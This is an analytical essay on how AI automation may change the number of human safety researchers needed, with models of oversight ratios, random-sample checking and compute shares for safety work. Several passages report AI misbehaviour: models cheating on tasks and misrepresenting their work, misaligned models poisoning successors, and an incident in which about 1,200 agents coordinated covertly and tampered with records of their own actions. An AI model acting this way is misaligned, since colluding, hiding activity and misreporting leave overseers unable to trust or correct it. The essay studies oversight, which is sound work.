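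In this model, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labor if research compute stays the same, but only twice the labor if compute doubles as well. So the true increase in labor could be well below Cotra's tenfold figure.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the opposite, that growth in compute hasn't accelerated. He concludes that extra labor has roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of compute limiting it, though he still finds a later shortage plausible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

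### Research without an automatic check

The evidence of large speed-ups comes mostly from well-specified tasks. In the study by Kinniment and colleagues, the models had to use judgment to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America attributes the difference to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

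Safety research includes a lot of work like this, so METR's result is more relevant to the headcount forecasts than a faster training script is. But the result comes from one test of one kind of work, and models have improved quickly on other tasks that once seemed to need human judgment.

The evidence from OpenAI's GPT-6 is weaker. Chan and colleagues report that it failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But the tasks cover AI research in general, so the failures don't show that the model is worse at safety research than at other research.

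Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than deciding which project to start, but the rise suggests that even research taste may not remain purely human for long.

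### Millions of AI researchers

Once AI systems can do research as well as experts, a developer could run a huge number of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. A simple way to make this kind of estimate is

AI researchers = tokens the developer can generate per day / tokens needed for one researcher-day of work

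A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a developer can generate 20 trillion tokens a day. That is equivalent to 2 million researchers if a model uses 10 million tokens to do what a researcher does in a day, or 200 million researchers if it uses 100,000. This hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how many tokens a day's research takes.

Even with the low figure, if 5% of the 2 million worked on safety, there would be 100,000 of them, about 166 times the 604 people in McAleese's technical count. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

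These estimates assume that the AI systems are as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's models. The formula can't test how good they are, because it counts tokens the same way whether they contain a discovery or an evaluation that nobody can use. It also assumes that the developer uses all of its computing power to run AI researchers, leaving none for customers or experiments.

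A large AI workforce would probably duplicate much work too, since copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas. If λ is 0.5, going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million multiplies output by about 32, not 1,000. If people and AI systems did the same job equally well, adding 1,000 people to that workforce would make almost no difference. The case for more human researchers then depends on work that AI can't do, or that people can't safely leave to it.

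### Fewer people or more?

In one scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as reported by The Decoder, people still set the direction, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If the same ratios held for safety research, even the largest headcount targets would fall to a few hundred people.

Whether that is realistic depends on how long people spend directing and checking the AI's work. Let N₀ be the number of people the field would need without AI, and a the share of the work that AI does. Let c be the time a person spends directing and checking AI work, as a fraction of the time it would take to do the work by hand, and v the amount of research compared with the original plan. The field then needs

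N = N₀ × v × (1 − a + a × c)

The table starts from a target of 10,000 people.

| Share of work AI does (a) | Checking takes 1% of the original time | Checking takes 20% | Checking takes 20%, with ten times as much research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 7,400 | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| 99% | 200 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, AI has to do essentially everything, and checking can take no more than 1% of the original time. Each person would have to direct and approve a year's worth of research in two and a half working days. If the 100 had to do the work of 100,000, each would have about two hours. Such speeds are plausible if software can verify the results, but hard to believe for a new theory of how to align a superhuman model.

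The forecast that safety will need more people relies on the last column. When AI reduces the effort research takes, organizations may do much more of it, and somebody has to decide what to investigate and whether to believe the results. The Decoder notes that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow part of a process limits how much faster the whole can get. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, AI can make the whole process at most ten times faster.

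More research doesn't necessarily require more staff, though. If the safety problem requires a fixed amount of work, AI lets the field finish sooner, and v stays at 1. But v rises if faster capabilities progress produces more models to test, or if AI systems pursue many weak ideas that people then have to sort through.

The bottleneck in code review does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from speeding up either. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. Capabilities researchers may need to check less because a higher benchmark score usually shows that a change worked, while safety researchers have no such score when they look for a flaw that a model hides. So c is probably higher for safety than for capabilities, and automation may reduce the need for safety staff more slowly.

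### What a person has to check

Some safety work will need little checking by people. Software can time a script, run a set of known attacks against a model or verify a formal proof. Models sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they did, so a person has to make sure that the test measures the right thing, but one good test can then check thousands of results.

People have to assess a new evaluation or a safety argument more directly. An AI reviewer couldn't simply take over this work, given how models did on METR's judgment tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a recent example of such an assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers needed private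 data as well as expertise to reach that judgment.

Results from a model that may be misaligned are the hardest to check. Chan and colleagues warn that such a model could "poison" the development of its successors. A copy of the same model may share its goals and so be a poor reviewer. Using AI to oversee AI reliably is still an unsolved problem. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Someone reading the records one agent at a time could easily have missed what the group was doing.

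### How many checkers?

One estimate starts from human teams, such as the one at Anthropic whose lead had 18 people reporting to them. At that ratio, the 100,000 AI researchers in the earlier example would need about 5,600 human leads. They would need 1,000 leads if each could oversee 100 AI researchers, and 100 leads if each could oversee 1,000. Nobody has measured how many AI researchers one person can oversee without missing serious mistakes, and the headcounts from these ratios cover most of the range of forecasts for the whole field.

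Reviewers could also check a random sample, as factory inspectors do. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of a model's work, the number of pieces they have to check for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To be likely to find a flaw that appears once in 1,000 pieces of work, reviewers need to check about 3,000 pieces, whether the model produces a hundred thousand or a hundred million. At half a working day per piece, this takes six researcher-years. A developer that starts using a new model every month and repeats the whole check each time needs about 72 reviewers. Nine such developers would need about 650.

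With sampling, therefore, the number of checkers doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI research, which is the best reason to doubt that safety will need tens of thousands of people to check AI work. But sampling works only for flaws that recur and that reviewers recognize. If reviewers recognize only half of the flaws, they have to check twice as many pieces. A single act of sabotage could do great damage, and reviewers who want a 95% chance of catching it would have to examine 95% of the model's work. Automated monitors can narrow the search, though people then have to decide how far to trust the monitors.

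Outside assessments need fewer people. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about six person-months, and repeating it every quarter at nine developers would take 19 people. That estimate doesn't cover checking whether each piece of research is sound, because METR studied how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less AI research themselves, they will lose the expertise needed to identify and fix problems. If this is right, the field should employ some people to do research that AI could do faster, so that they can recognize mistakes later. Organizations that stop training junior researchers because AI can do their work may save supervisors' time now but have too few reviewers within a few years.

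### Counting compute instead of people

If AI systems do most of the research, the amount of safety work depends largely on how much computing power they get. A target could then be a share of compute instead of a number of people, as it was in OpenAI's abandoned 20% pledge. A newer proposal from the AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for customers, limit which models a developer may use for research, and cap the monthly risk.

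Setting minimums for both safety and customers also limits capabilities research. If safety had to receive at least 20% and customers at least 50%, for example, at most 30% would remain for capabilities. A headcount target limits capabilities research only if developers move researchers from capabilities to safety.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where extra compute for safety should come from. In its baseline, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. With this split, the model has AI taking 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts, and people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it.

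In the model, a regulator can move compute from customers to safety as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months of average service. The regulator does best to move relatively more compute early, because AI systems are weaker then, so customers lose less, and because early safety knowledge reduces every later risk. This reallocation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower baseline.

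The baseline chance is a judgment about risk, not a measurement. The model adds up risk over time into a cumulative hazard H, which is related to the chance of catastrophe P by

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A fall from 75% to 51% means H drops from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% means it drops from 0.29 to 0.15. In both cases, the extra safety compute removes about half the hazard. This estimate depends on further assumptions about how well compute produces safety knowledge and how much that knowledge reduces the danger. Someone who thinks current alignment research is mostly useless should expect a much smaller benefit from the same compute.

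Human researchers have more time if the compute for safety comes from capabilities research, because this delays new capabilities. In Gan's baseline, halving the share for capabilities research slows its pace by 29%. Taking the compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it sacrifices less if customers would receive more than 63.5% of the compute after the 18 months. Gan notes that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At such a company, taking compute from capabilities research would sacrifice less and also give people longer to check the safety work.

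Outsiders would struggle to enforce a compute share, because it is harder to tell whether an experiment is about safety or capabilities than to tell that a company is using its chips. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Safety research still needs people even if a developer sets a compute target for it. If the research follows the formula that Tadepalli uses for software progress, doubling the compute for experiments while labor stays the same raises output by only 37%. A developer could come closer to doubling output by using some of the new compute to run more AI researchers, but only if people can set worthwhile questions for them and check the additional results.
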